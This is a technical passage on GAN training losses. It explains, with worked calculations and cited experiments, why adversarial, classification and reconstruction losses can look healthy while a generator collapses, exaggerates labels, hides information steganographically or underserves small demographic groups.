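Because the discriminator changes at every step, the generator's loss can rise when its images get worse or when the discriminator improves. It can stay flat while both networks improve, or while neither does. For example, one would expect a loss of 0.693 from a perfect generator paired with an excellent discriminator, but also from a useless generator paired with an untrained one.

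Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues (2020), in *On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, trained an ordinary GAN on points clustered in a ring, varying the learning rates and the order of updates to make it converge, collapse to a few clusters or diverge. In the run that converged, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's loss rose before both levelled off. The curves behaved similarly under stable collapse and under divergence. Average losses were much lower in the diverging run than in the successful one, so choosing the run with the lower losses would have meant choosing a failed one. Although the experiment used toy data, it is enough to rule out a general rule for judging success from the shape of the curves.

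A settled loss curve is evidence that a GAN trained stably, but not that its generator covers all of the data. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) tests GANs on StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits and so fall into 1,000 classes. An ordinary GAN with penalties on the discriminator's slope at both real and generated images trained stably but produced only 693 of the classes. With the same penalties and a loss that makes the discriminator compare real and generated images in pairs, the GAN produced all 1,000. Both versions diverged early when the penalty applied only at real images.

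Losses sometimes reveal a severe collapse. *Learning and Generating Diverse Residential Load Patterns Using GAN with Weakly-Supervised Training* (2025) describes a GAN that generates household electricity use patterns. Early in training, the losses fluctuated without showing any progress, even though plots showed the samples gradually covering more of the real data. Later, the discriminator began to dominate, the generator's loss rose sharply, and the generator started to produce similar patterns whatever its random input. A separate measure of the distance between real and generated data rose at the same point. The generator's loss was a usable warning in this case, but the collapse affected nearly all of the output.

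*A Generative Deep Learning and Explainable Machine Learning Framework for Heat Transfer* (2025) reports a Wasserstein GAN for images of porous materials, and infers from the behaviour of its two losses that training was stable and avoided mode collapse. It is reasonable to infer stability, but the losses don't rule out mode collapse, because a collapsed generator can have equally steady curves. Showing that the generator avoided collapse would require counting the kinds of structure it generated.

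Other researchers have stopped relying on the losses. *Financial time series augmentation using transformer based GAN architecture* (2026) calls GAN losses "uninterpretable" and monitors training with two external distances between real and generated series. *Generative modelling powered by room-temperature polariton condensates* (2026) warns that collapsed models can reach "deceptively good loss values". In that experiment, a pre-trained classifier checked at every epoch how often the generator's images showed the specified digit. The check works because each image is labelled with the digit it should show, and few subgroups of people come with comparable labels.

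### A loss that tracks image quality

The best case for trusting an adversarial loss comes from the Wasserstein GAN. Its loss is designed to estimate the *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average distance that probability must travel to turn one distribution into the other. Arjovsky and colleagues show the advantage with two parallel line segments. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the segments is 0.693 whenever they are apart, however close they are, and zero when they coincide. The Wasserstein distance is the gap between them, so it shrinks steadily as they get closer. A generator could therefore improve for a long time while a loss based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence stayed flat.

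When Arjovsky and colleagues trained two generator designs on photographs of bedrooms, the Wasserstein loss fell as the images improved. In a third run, with very high learning rates, training failed, and neither the loss nor the images changed. With the standard GAN loss, the estimated divergence often stayed close to 0.69 or rose, even while one generator's images were getting better. The researchers saw no sign of mode collapse in any Wasserstein run. They attribute this to training the discriminator close to its optimum before each generator step, which keeps the generator from exploiting a fixed discriminator.

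Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, introduced the gradient penalty that StarGAN uses, and found that the loss still converged towards a minimum on bedroom images. They also trained large networks without regularisation on only 1,000 handwritten digits and compared the loss on those digits with the loss on validation digits. With the gradient penalty, the distance estimated on the training digits gradually rose while the estimate on the validation digits fell. The discriminator had overfitted, and once this happens, they write, "all bets are off" about the link between loss and quality. A validation curve would expose this problem, but StarGAN's code logs only the loss on training batches.

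Arjovsky and colleagues did not propose the Wasserstein GAN loss as a way to compare different models, since its scale depends on the discriminator. They also noted that a discriminator's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to the true Wasserstein distance. In Arora and colleagues' terms, a Wasserstein GAN actually minimises a neural net distance.

*Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*, by Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues, measured the error in a discriminator's estimate of the Wasserstein distance. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 small photographs and calculated the exact distance between them, 41.21. They then trained a discriminator with the gradient penalty on the same sets for 300,000 steps, whereas in normal training it gets at most about ten before the generator changes. Its estimate was still about a tenth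 of the true value. In a second test, on points in the plane where sampling error was negligible, the true distance at the end of training was 6.92 times the estimate.

An estimate that is ten times too small might still rise and fall with the true value, so these numbers alone do not make the curve useless. A third experiment is more troubling for StarGAN because, like StarGAN, it used CelebA faces and the gradient penalty. The faces improved with training, but the loss did not fall. Stanczuk and colleagues explain that the loss measures the generator's performance against its current discriminator, so it is ambiguous in the same way as an ordinary GAN's loss. A Wasserstein loss tracked quality in the bedroom experiments but not in the CelebA experiment, so its users would have to check whether it does for their own model and data.

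Even when another method made the loss closely match the exact distance between batches of faces, the generator produced blurry images. Stanczuk and colleagues traced this to the distance itself. In their comparison of CelebA photographs, a batch of copies of the average face was 47.91 from random batches of real faces on average, closer than a batch of real faces was. A generator could therefore lower this loss by replacing varied faces with their average. That would be the worst outcome for a small group, since the average face depends mainly on the majority. Larger batches are not a practical remedy. The researchers extrapolate that even for a simple 20-dimensional bell curve, reducing the error to 0.1 would take more than $10^{20}$ samples.

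### Would an exact distance reveal a small group?

Suppose that these difficulties disappeared and the loss equalled the Wasserstein distance between the full distributions. Let a generator produce a group at share $\rho$ instead of its true share $\pi$, with perfect images of everyone. The two distributions then differ only in the weight on the group, $p_{\text{data}} - p_{\text{model}} = (\pi-\rho)(p_{\text{group}} - p_{\text{rest}})$, and the distance is

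$$W(p_{\text{data}}, p_{\text{model}}) = (\pi - \rho)\; W(p_{\text{group}}, p_{\text{rest}})$$

for $\rho$ below $\pi$. Omitting a 5 per cent group costs 5 per cent of the distance between that group's faces and everyone else's, and halving its share costs 2.5 per cent. Poor rendering has a similar limit. If the shares are right but the group's generated faces are a distance $w$ from its real ones, the total is at most $\pi w$.

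The distance between groups may be small because it depends on pixels, and photographs of two groups can have similar backgrounds, poses and lighting. A loss based on this distance would be zero only for a perfect generator, which is an advantage over a loss with an unknown minimum. But no trained generator reaches zero, and a small positive value could come from a slight blur in all the images as easily as from subgroup bias.

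In StarGAN, the closest measure of this distance is the gap between the average scores of real and edited photographs, excluding the gradient penalty. The generator's curve can drift for the reasons given earlier. If edited faces from a group making up 5 per cent of the data score 2 points below the group's real photographs, and everyone else's edits score the same as their originals, the gap is 0.1. The gap would also be 0.1 if edits scored an average of 0.1 points lower in every group.

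### The duality gap

A GAN's losses lack a reference level because each network is scored only against its current opponent. Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed scoring each against the strongest opponent one can find. Let $M(G,D)$ be the GAN's objective divided by two, which the discriminator tries to raise and the generator to lower. The *duality gap* of a pair of networks is

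$$\mathrm{DG}(G,D) = \max_{D'} M(G,D') - \min_{G'} M(G',D)$$

One can estimate it at any point in training as follows:

1. Freeze both networks.
2. Copy the discriminator and train the copy against the frozen generator for a fixed number of steps. Record the objective, $M_1$.
3. Copy the generator and train that copy against the frozen discriminator. Record the objective, $M_2$.
4. Subtract $M_2$ from $M_1$.

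Grnarova and colleagues split the data into three parts, one for training the GAN, one for finding the strongest opponents and one for measuring the result. Otherwise an opponent could score well by memorising the images it is tested on.

In theory, the gap is never negative and is zero at a *Nash equilibrium*, where neither network can do better by changing alone, so it has a known best value, unlike the ordinary loss curves. For networks of unlimited capacity, the gap is also at least as large as the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JS). The first term equals $-\ln 2 + \mathrm{JS}$, by the formula for the ideal discriminator. The second is at most $-\ln 2$, because one of the possible generators reproduces the data exactly, and no discriminator can push the objective above $-\ln 2$ against it. The difference between the two terms is therefore at least JS.

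On three toy datasets, the gap went to zero when the GAN learned the distribution, and it was large and unsteady when the generator kept jumping between clusters. Grnarova and colleagues then trained a GAN on handwritten digits that collapsed to a single class and stayed there. The gap was flat, as it would be after successful training, but it was not zero, so the trend alone would not have revealed the collapse.

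The first term alone, which Grnarova and colleagues call the *minimax loss*, depends only on the generator and takes less computation. On the toy data it fell as the generator covered more clusters. Two of these datasets had 20 and 25 clusters, so if the clusters were equal in size, each held 5 or 4 per cent of the data. That is encouraging, although well-separated clusters in the plane are much easier to distinguish than groups of faces. Grnarova and colleagues also followed a GAN trained on CelebA and found that the gap, which is also an average over all faces, tracked the GAN's progress while the ordinary losses did not.

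### A flaw in the estimate

Sidheekh and colleagues identified a weakness in the search for the strongest opponent. Each copy starts from the current parameters and follows the gradient. When training has settled, both gradients are close to zero, so neither copy moves, $M_1$ equals $M_2$, and the estimated gap is zero. This happens at a Nash equilibrium, but also at other stationary points, where one of the networks could do much better if it first moved slightly away from that point. The estimate can therefore fail when the loss curves are flat.

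Their remedy is to add a small amount of random noise to each copy's parameters before the search. If the pair is at an equilibrium, the copy returns to roughly where it started and the gap stays near zero. If the pair is at another kind of stationary point, the noise usually lets the search escape and find a stronger opponent, so the gap becomes positive.

Sidheekh and colleagues compared the two estimates on toy clusters under convergence, collapse and divergence. Both were close to zero after convergence. After collapse or divergence, the original estimate was still very close to zero, while the perturbed one settled at or oscillated around positive values. The perturbed estimate also distinguished convergence from divergence on handwritten digits and, with a Wasserstein GAN, on small photographs and CelebA faces. Grnarova and colleagues had found a non-zero gap for a GAN that collapsed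 on digits, which suggests that the original estimate does not always fail. Perhaps that GAN had not completely stopped changing.

Too much noise would make a good model look like a bad one. In 50 trials per setting on the ring of clusters, the perturbed gap rose with the noise even for a GAN that had converged, though more slowly than for GANs that had failed. A noise radius close to the standard deviation of the network's weights separated the two.

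The method also assumes that an equilibrium exists, which is not guaranteed for real networks. In *On Characterizing GAN Convergence Through Proximal Duality Gap*, Sidheekh, Aimen and Krishnan (2021) extended the measure to a wider class of end points that includes Nash equilibria, and related the new gap to the divergence between real and generated data.

### The duality gap and a missing group

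For the generator that omits a 5 per cent group, the size of the duality gap depends on what the discriminator has learned. If the discriminator answers 1/2 for every image, the gap is 0.018 nats, the smallest value that the proof allows. Suppose instead that it returns 0.9 for the missing group and 0.49 for everyone else. The first term of the gap is still $-0.675$, but a new generator could now exploit the high score by producing nothing but members of the group, which would bring the second term down to

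$$\tfrac12\left[0.05\ln 0.9 + 0.95\ln 0.49\right] + \tfrac12\ln 0.1 \approx -1.493$$

The gap is then about 0.82, more than 40 times as large, although the generator is the same. The minimax loss would be unchanged because it depends only on the generator.

In principle, the duality gap can be far more sensitive to a small group than any average is. For this to happen, the discriminator must already have learned that the group's faces indicate a real photograph, and the copied generator must learn to produce those faces within a few hundred steps, starting from a network that never produces them. If either condition fails, the estimate can stay close to zero even when the whole group is missing from the generator's output.

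## What do classification and reconstruction losses miss?

An adversarial loss compares generated images with real ones as a whole, but StarGAN's other two losses are narrower. The classification loss depends on whether a classifier finds the requested label in the edited photograph, and the reconstruction loss depends on whether the generator can undo its own edit. A generator can bring either loss close to zero while misrepresenting the people in its pictures. Even a generator that matched the data perfectly would usually have a classification loss above zero.

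### Why the lowest classification loss is not the best

The classification loss for StarGAN's generator follows that of AC-GAN, the *auxiliary classifier GAN* that Odena, Olah and Shlens introduced in *Conditional Image Synthesis With Auxiliary Classifier GANs* (2016). AC-GAN generates an image from random numbers and a class label instead of editing a photograph, as StarGAN does.

Let $Q$ be the joint distribution of generated images $X$ and requested labels $Y$, and let $C(Y \mid X)$ be the probability that the classifier gives to the requested label. Adding and subtracting $\log Q(Y \mid X)$ splits the generator's classification loss into two parts:

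$$-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log C(Y \mid X)] = \mathrm{KL}(Q_{Y \mid X}\,\|\,C_{Y \mid X}) + H_Q(Y \mid X)$$

The divergence measures how far the classifier's probabilities are from the actual frequency of each label given the generated image. The entropy $H_Q$ measures how uncertain the requested label is, given only the image. The generator minimises the sum of the two, so it can lower its loss by avoiding images whose label is ambiguous. *Twin Auxiliary Classifiers GAN* (Gong, Xu and colleagues, 2019) traced AC-GAN's lack of variety to the entropy term.

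Because real images are often ambiguous, a generator that matches the data can have a higher classification loss than one that does not. Suppose that annotators call a certain shade of hair blond in 60 per cent of photographs and brown in the other 40. A generator that reproduces this pattern has a loss of 0.673 nats on such images. The loss falls to 0.511 if the generator produces the shade only when the request is for blond hair, and to 0.010 if it replaces the shade with a bright blond that the classifier recognises with 99 per cent confidence.

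This suggests using the same classifier's loss on real photographs as a reference level for the curve. If the edited photographs and their labels matched the data exactly, the two losses would be equal. A much lower loss on edited photographs would suggest exaggeration. StarGAN's code logs both losses, but it measures the loss on real photographs using the training set, which the classifier may have partly memorised.

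Gong and colleagues also proved that the problem can persist even when the adversarial loss is perfect and the generated images as a whole match the data exactly. The generator that minimises the classification loss always pairs an image with the classifier's most likely label. For any one image, the loss is linear in the label probabilities, so its minimum puts all the probability on one label. Each class then contains only images from its own side of the classifier's boundary.

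### The digits that disappeared

Shu, Bui and Ermon (2017) had already demonstrated the effect in *AC-GAN Learns a Biased Distribution*, using a dataset built to provoke it. They sorted handwritten digits into two classes, one with zeros and ones, the other with zeros and twos. A zero was equally likely to come from either class, so even an ideal classifier would give it a probability of 1/2 for each label. Zeros made up half of the data, but the generator produced fewer of them as the weight $\lambda$ on its classification loss rose, and above $\lambda = 2$ it produced almost none.

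One can calculate the effect for ideal networks. If zeros make up a fraction $z$ of the output, the classification loss is $z \ln 2$, which falls steadily as zeros disappear. The adversarial loss pushes the other way, but it is flat at its minimum, so losing the first few zeros costs almost nothing. The generator minimises $2\,\mathrm{JS}(z) + \lambda z \ln 2$, and setting the derivative to zero gives

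$$\frac{z\,(1.5 - z)}{(0.5 + z)(1 - z)} = 2^{-\lambda}$$

| Weight $\lambda$ | Zeros in the output | Classification loss | Ideal discriminator's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.347 | 1.386 |
| 0.3 | 40% | 0.276 | 1.376 |
| 1 | 22% | 0.152 | 1.299 |
| 2 | 10% | 0.066 | 1.177 |

Any weight above zero reduces the share of zeros. At a weight of 1, more than half of the zeros are gone, and the classification loss is less than half that of a perfect generator.

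Shu and colleagues found that AC-GAN, trained on ordinary handwritten digits, favoured plain 1s over 1s with serifs, which look more like 2s. They also calculated the Inception Score, which is high when a classifier recognises each image confidently and the classes appear equally often. The generated digits scored 9.94 and the real digits 9.80, even though the generator had neglected the 1s with serifs.

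Gong and colleagues repeated the two-class experiment with weights from 0.5 to 3 and found the same decline in zeros. Their remedy, TAC-GAN, adds a second classifier trained only on generated images, and trains the generator to make that classifier's task harder. This cancels the entropy term, and the share of zeros stayed close to 50 per cent at every weight. They also trained AC-GAN and TAC-GAN on photographs of 200 people, with each person as a class. AC-GAN produced nearly the same picture of a given person every time. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) uses a pretrained network's features to measure the distance between real and generated images. It was 95.70 for AC-GAN and 29.12 for TAC-GAN.

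### How much variety AC-GAN loses in practice

The size of the effect depends heavily on the weight. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, Gong and colleagues reported an FID of 82.45 for AC-GAN and 7.22 for TAC-GAN, both with a weight of 1. They noted that AC-GAN needs a very small weight to score well. *Conditional GANs with Auxiliary Discriminative Classifier* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gave AC-GAN a weight of 0.2 and, in its setup, reported FIDs of 11.24 for AC-GAN and 10.38 for TAC-GAN. But the overall FID hid most of the difference between AC-GAN and the paper's own model, ADC-GAN, which scored 83.06 and 49.24 when FID was calculated within each class.

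Hou and colleagues also combined the classifiers with different adversarial losses. Precision, the fraction of generated images that look real, hardly distinguished AC-GAN from ADC-GAN on CIFAR-100. Recall did:

| Adversarial loss | AC-GAN precision | AC-GAN recall | ADC-GAN precision | ADC-GAN recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (non-saturating) | 73% | 8% | 74% | 70% |
| Hinge | 76% | 36% | 74% | 70% |
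| Wasserstein with gradient penalty | 69% | 54% | 71% | 68% |

StarGAN uses the last of these losses, with which AC-GAN lost the least variety, so the worst figures probably overstate its problem.

The two groups of researchers disagree about the root cause. For a classifier that has learned the real data perfectly, Hou and colleagues showed that the generator's classification loss equals

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q_{X,Y}\,\|\,P_{X,Y}) - \mathrm{KL}(Q_X\,\|\,P_X) + H_Q(Y \mid X)$$

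where $P$ is the distribution of the real data. TAC-GAN removes the entropy, but the term with the minus sign remains, and it lowers the loss when the images as a whole move *away* from the data. Hou and colleagues therefore blame a classifier that takes no account of how generated images differ from real ones. ADC-GAN's classifier has separate labels for, say, a real cat and a generated cat, which leaves only the first term. *GANs Conditioning Methods* (2024), a survey, follows the explanation from Gong and colleagues. The formula supports both accounts, since the entropy explains the loss of variety and the negative term explains why removing the entropy is not a complete cure.

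StarGAN cannot drop a photograph that a user supplies, so the same pressure would affect its edits instead. The edits would probably exaggerate the requested label, for example with very bright blond hair or heavily stereotyped signs of gender.

### A classifier that knows the majority best

The classifier may also be worse at recognising labels in a small group. Deviyani notes that models trained on unbalanced data often do poorly on the smallest classes, and cites Buolamwini and Gebru's finding that commercial gender classifiers were more accurate for people with lighter skin. StarGAN's classifier learns from the same photographs as its generator, so an imbalance in the data affects both. In Deviyani's training set, for instance, 1,280 of 14,224 people were 65 or older.

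An inaccurate classifier can make the loss too high or too low. If its training data includes few dark-skinned people with blond hair, a correct edit may have a high loss, which pushes the generator towards the way blond hair looks on the majority. If nearly everyone with blond hair in the data has pale skin, the classifier may also treat pale skin as evidence of blond hair, in which case lightening someone's face lowers the classification loss. Plotting the loss separately for each group would not necessarily expose these errors, because the same classifier would be used to compute the loss.

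### Information hidden in the picture

The reconstruction loss should discourage such changes, because the generator has to turn the edited face back into the original. It is a version of *cycle consistency*, which the earlier model CycleGAN uses to translate between two sets of images without matching pairs. A generator $F$ translates an image $x$, a second generator $G$ translates it back, and the loss penalises the difference between $G(F(x))$ and $x$. This assumes that $G$ can recover the image only if $F$ has kept its content visible.

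Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found that this assumption can fail. They trained CycleGAN on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. It turned new photographs into realistic maps and recovered the photographs almost perfectly, including details that the maps did not show. In one example, a white roof with black dots became a plain grey area on the map, but the dots reappeared in the reconstruction. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the maps, a faint, fine-grained pattern appeared in areas that had looked empty.

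They then altered the maps to find out which information in them $G$ used. Imperceptible random noise, with a standard deviation of about 3 out of 256 brightness levels, changed the reconstruction almost as much as stronger noise did. Compressing the map as a JPEG destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied smoothly over two or more pixels had little effect. Most of the information about the photograph was therefore in the faint pattern rather than the visible map.

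The reconstruction loss rewards $F$ for hiding information in the map. One map fits many photographs with different roof colours and tree positions, so an accurate map alone does not contain enough information to recover the original photograph. $F$ can lower the reconstruction loss only by adding the missing information to the map, but the adversarial loss penalises outputs that don't look like maps. Encoding the information in a faint pattern keeps both losses low. $G$ also became more sensitive during training, so smaller and smaller changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

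Face editing poses the same problem. Once brown hair has been changed to blond, the original shade is no longer visible in the image. *High-Fidelity and Arbitrary Face Editing* (2021) reports several attempts to stop cycle-consistent models from hiding such information in the edited image. Flipping, rotating, rescaling or recolouring the images during training did not work. Adding noise helped somewhat, but the edited faces lacked fine detail.

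If a model lightens a dark-skinned person's face when it makes the hair blond, but also hides the original skin tone in the edited image, it can restore that tone during reconstruction and keep the reconstruction loss low. Splitting the loss by group would not reveal the lightening, even if the model did this to everyone in the group, because the loss never compares the edited face with the original. Compressing the edited image before reconstruction would at least reveal that the model relies on a hidden signal.

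### Tumours that appeared and disappeared

*Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation* (Cohen, Luck and Honari, 2018) showed how badly a translation can go wrong despite a reconstruction loss. Its models converted synthetic brain MRI scans from one image type, Flair, to another, T1. The scans came in matching pairs, so the correct translation was known. Half of the 1,700 image slices showed a tumour. Cohen and colleagues built training sets from 1,400 slices and tested on the other 300, 53 per cent of which showed tumours.

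They compared three models:

- CycleGAN, which learned from unpaired scans with an adversarial and a reconstruction loss.
- A conditional GAN, which learned from pairs, with a discriminator that saw the original scan alongside its translation.
- A network without a discriminator, which minimised the pixel difference from the correct T1 scan.

They trained 11 versions of each of the three models, varying the share of T1 training images with tumours from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 10. CycleGAN's Flair training images were always half healthy and half with tumours, while the paired models needed the same proportion in their T1 and Flair images. A separate classifier with 80 per cent accuracy then labelled each translated test scan as healthy or showing a tumour. If a model translated faithfully, these labels would not depend on the model's training set.

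With CycleGAN, the share of translated scans with tumours rose with the share of T1 training images that had them. The model removed tumours from patients' scans when those training images were all healthy, and added tumours to healthy brains when they all showed tumours. The conditional GAN's results were more stable when measured by the classifier, but its pixel error varied with the share of tumour images in training. The network without a discriminator was the least affected, and failed mainly on tumours when its training images contained none. In example scans, tumours also grew or faded as the training share changed, even where the classification stayed the same.

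The adversarial loss favours the wrong translation when half of the Flair scans show tumours but none of the T1 training scans do. A faithful translator then produces tumours that are absent from the real T1 scans, so the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.216 nats and an ideal discriminator's loss is 0.955. If the translator erases every tumour and is otherwise perfect, the divergence is zero and the loss is 1.386, the value that indicates success. The reconstruction loss does not rule out this erasure, because the translator can encode the tumour invisibly and restore it afterwards.

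Cohen and colleagues' classifier was wrong one time in five, so the trend is more reliable than any single rate. They called their opening example a caricature, and the most extreme training sets are unrealistic, but milder distortions occur without deliberate manipulation. *Cross-modal tumor segmentation using generative blending augmentation and self training* (2023) found that CycleGAN weakened the contrast of tumours in translated scans, and that the tumours' appearance varied unacceptably between training runs. Cohen and colleagues advised against using translated scans for diagnosis, though not against using them to train other models.

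A review of cancer imaging, *Data synthesis and adversarial networks* (2021), suggests adding a reconstruction loss for the area around a tumour when the data include its outline. A loss averaged over the whole image gives little weight to errors in a small area. A local loss avoids this problem, but only for features that someone has already marked.

The same pressure can arise in StarGAN, because it shuffles labels between photographs. Suppose 15 per cent of faces in the data have blond hair, and one group makes up 5 per cent of the data but only 1 per cent of its members are blond. Blond members of the group then appear in 0.05 per cent of real photographs but, if the edits are faithful, in about 0.75 per cent of edited ones. An ideal discriminator with a logarithmic loss would give such a picture only a 6 per cent chance of being real, however realistic it looked. The generator could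 improve its adversarial loss by making these people look like members of another group.

### Groups with unequal reconstruction error

Reconstruction can favour one group even without a discriminator. *The Price of Fair PCA* (Samadi, Tantipongpipat and colleagues, 2018) studied principal component analysis (PCA), which is much simpler than a neural network. PCA compresses each image to $d$ numbers and restores it from them, using the $d$ directions in the data that give the lowest average squared error. These directions can be calculated exactly, so incomplete training cannot explain any difference in error between groups.

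Samadi and colleagues used PCA to compress photographs of faces, each 42 by 42 pixels, to a few dimensions. The average reconstruction error was higher for women than for men, and at 20 dimensions the gap was up to 10 per cent of the total error. The gap remained when they drew samples of 1,000 faces with men and women equally likely, so women's smaller share of the data did not fully explain it.

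A higher error might only mean that women's photographs in this collection are harder to compress. To allow for this, Samadi and colleagues calculated an excess loss for each sex, which is its error minus the lowest error PCA could reach with the same number of dimensions if fitted to that sex alone. Women's excess loss was also much higher on the full dataset, so using a single set of directions for both sexes had raised women's error more than men's. Choosing the directions to equalise the two excess losses improved the result for women and worsened it for men, so the average error had concealed a trade-off between the sexes.

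Which group has the higher reconstruction error can depend on how the data is represented. *Closing the Gap in the Trade-off between Fair Representations and Accuracy* (2024) converted the same documents to numbers in two ways and applied PCA to each version. With one method, the reconstruction error was lower for documents relating to Muslims, and with the other it was lower on average for those relating to Hindus.

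*Are generative models fair?* (2025) found a gap between light and dark skin in a variational autoencoder (VAE) whose training loss had converged. A VAE is a neural network that compresses an image into a distribution over short codes and restores it from a code drawn at random from that distribution. The researchers used images of skin diseases and compared the two lightest skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale with the two darkest. They trained the VAE on 1,668 images that were all of light skin, half light and half dark, or all of dark skin, and tested it on 500 images from each group. They repeated the whole experiment ten times.

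Each group's error fell as its share of the training set rose, but with equal shares, the error was still clearly higher for dark skin. It was also higher for dark skin when each group was tested on a model trained only on the other group, and slightly higher when each was tested on a model trained only on its own. The VAE's uncertainty estimate was about the same for both groups, so it did not indicate the higher error for dark skin.

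The cause of the gap is unclear. The example images of light skin show well-defined lesions, while those of dark skin show more diffuse rashes, which may be harder to reconstruct. The groups also differed considerably in their mix of specific diseases. Without an excess loss like the one Samadi and colleagues calculated, we cannot tell how much of the gap a better model could remove. Still, the experiment shows that a converged loss and equal group shares do not guarantee equal errors.

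### Many faces that fit the same pixels

A pixel loss can also be close to zero for everyone and still leave a person's appearance open. Menon, Damian and colleagues (2020), in *PULSE*, presented a method for turning a small, blurry photograph of a face into a large, sharp one. PULSE looks for a sharp face that matches the blurry photograph when scaled down. Its *downscaling loss* is

$$\lVert \mathrm{DS}(G(z)) - x_{\text{low}} \rVert_p^p$$

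where $x_{\text{low}}$ is the blurry photograph, $\mathrm{DS}$ scales an image down, and $G$ is StyleGAN, a GAN that has already learned to generate faces. This is not a training loss. StyleGAN's parameters stay fixed, and PULSE minimises the loss anew for each photograph by adjusting the input $z$. Its convergence therefore gives information about one search, not about how well StyleGAN learned its data.

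Many different faces satisfy the constraint. When PULSE enlarges an image 32 times in each direction, it produces 1,024 output pixels for every input pixel. Menon and colleagues show visibly different faces that all scale down to the same blurry picture. The loss is equally low for each, so it cannot be used to identify the right person, or even the right group. The result depends on where the search starts and which faces StyleGAN readily produces. If StyleGAN rarely generates members of a small group, the search is more likely to return someone from another group.

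Training a network on pairs of blurry and sharp photographs doesn't remove the ambiguity. The output with the lowest expected squared error is the average of all the faces that fit the blurry input, just as denoising in a diffusion model produces an average. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.8 in 95 per cent of these faces and 0.4 in the other 5 per cent. The best prediction under squared error is 0.78, close to the majority's value. Under absolute error, which StarGAN uses in its reconstruction loss, the best prediction is the median, 0.8, which the minority's value doesn't affect.

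### How the terms trade off

StarGAN gives its reconstruction loss ten times the weight of its other two losses, so a fall of 0.01 in it offsets a rise of 0.1 in either of them. When the weighted total stops falling, each loss may still be well above its own minimum. In the digits example, with a weight of 1, losing more than half of the zeros raises the adversarial part by 0.087 but lowers the classification loss by 0.195. The biased generator therefore has a lower total than the perfect one, and further training would not bring the zeros back. *Improved Input Reprogramming for GAN Conditioning* (2022) gives two examples in which AC-GAN with a Wasserstein loss provably learns a biased distribution in this way.

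A classification loss can be designed to avoid this conflict. When Hou and colleagues varied the balance between the adversarial and classification losses, AC-GAN's FID became much worse as the classification loss gained weight. ADC-GAN's FID stayed good even without the ordinary discriminator, because both of its losses are lowest when the generator matches the data.

Each of StarGAN's losses does detect the failure that it was designed to prevent. The following table shows how the three would respond to a request for blond hair:

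| What the generator does | Adversarial loss | Classification loss | Reconstruction loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns the photograph unchanged | Low | High | Low |
| Returns a realistic blond stranger | Low | Low | High |
| Makes the hair blond but leaves obvious artefacts | High | Low | Low |
| Makes the hair blond, lightens the skin and hides the original tone in the image | Low | Low | Low |

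None of the three losses compares the skin in the edited photograph with the skin in the original, so they cannot distinguish the last case from a correct edit.

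## What did group-by-group tests of GANs find?

The calculations so far show what a GAN's losses could miss, but not how often trained GANs fail small groups. Measuring that takes group labels and someone to judge the generated pictures, and only a few researchers have done it. Their experiments, from 2018 to 2024, tested the GANs of the time. The results conflict on whether small groups make up a smaller share of the generated pictures than of the training data. Several suggest that pictures of small groups look worse, but much of that evidence comes from human raters, whose own preferences may affect their judgments.

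### A group left out of training

In the most extreme test, Khan and Mahmoud trained StarGAN only on CelebA's photographs of white people, starting from five random initialisations. They then used the resulting models to change the age, facial hair, hair colour or hair style of people in two sets of new photographs, one of white people and one of everyone else. Three raters each compared 300 pairs, with one edited face from each set, and chose the better picture based on its realism, the success of the edit and how well it preserved the person's identity. They preferred the white face in 60 per cent of the comparisons for men and 53 per cent for women.

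If half of the 900 judgements concerned each sex, chance alone would produce a 3-point deviation from an even split about one time in five, so the result for women is weak. Chance would almost never produce the 10-point deviation for men. The raters also knew more of the white celebrities, 85 per cent against 65 per cent. Khan and Mahmoud argue that the true gap is therefore larger than the measured gap, but this follows only if people judge edits to familiar faces more harshly, which the study did not test. The study also did not train a second StarGAN on the other group, so we can't tell whether the raters were responding to an effect of the training data or to a difference between the two sets of photographs.

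The training data in this experiment included no faces from the second group, so none of the training losses depended on how well StarGAN edited those faces. The experiment therefore tests transfer to new people, not how a GAN treats a minority in its own data. Transfer still matters in practice, since the users of a photo-editing app may look quite unlike the people in its training set.

### Do GANs make small groups smaller?

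Jain, Olmo and colleagues (2020), in *Imperfect ImaGANation*, tested how GANs handle minorities that are present in the training data. They collected 17,245 photographs of engineering professors from 47 US universities and trained two GANs on them for 50 passes. One was DCGAN, an early, widely used design, and the other was ProGAN, a later one that builds up an image from low to high resolution. They trained each model three times and took 50 images from each run. Crowdworkers labelled the generated images and 50 of the real photographs, and a majority vote decided each label.

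Among the real photographs, 20 per cent had mostly feminine features and 24 per cent showed non-white skin. In DCGAN's output, these shares fell to 6.67 and 1.33 per cent. ProGAN roughly preserved the share of feminine faces, but its share of non-white faces fell to 11.33 per cent.

These percentages are imprecise because they come from small samples. The 20 per cent is 10 photographs out of 50, so the share in the whole collection could plausibly be between about 9 and 31 per cent. DCGAN's 1.33 per cent is 2 images out of 150. Its fall in non-white faces is still too large to be a sampling accident ($p = 2.7 \times 10^{-8}$). The evidence against ProGAN is weaker. The same test on its 17 non-white faces out of 150 gives a p-value of about 0.014, not the 0.001 that Jain and colleagues report.

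A larger test of gender used Microsoft's commercial face classifier on 5,000 real photographs and 5,000 images from each model. The classifier labelled 16.5 per cent of the real faces as female, compared with 11.8 per cent of DCGAN's. ProGAN's share was only 1.7 points lower than that of the real photographs, a difference most researchers would not call significant (p = 0.09). AdaGAN, which was designed to prevent mode collapse, had the lowest share at 3.9 per cent, though its images were so poor that the classifier could not assign a gender to 11.8 per cent of them. DCGAN kept about 70 per cent of women's original share by the classifier's count, compared with a third by the crowdworkers' count.

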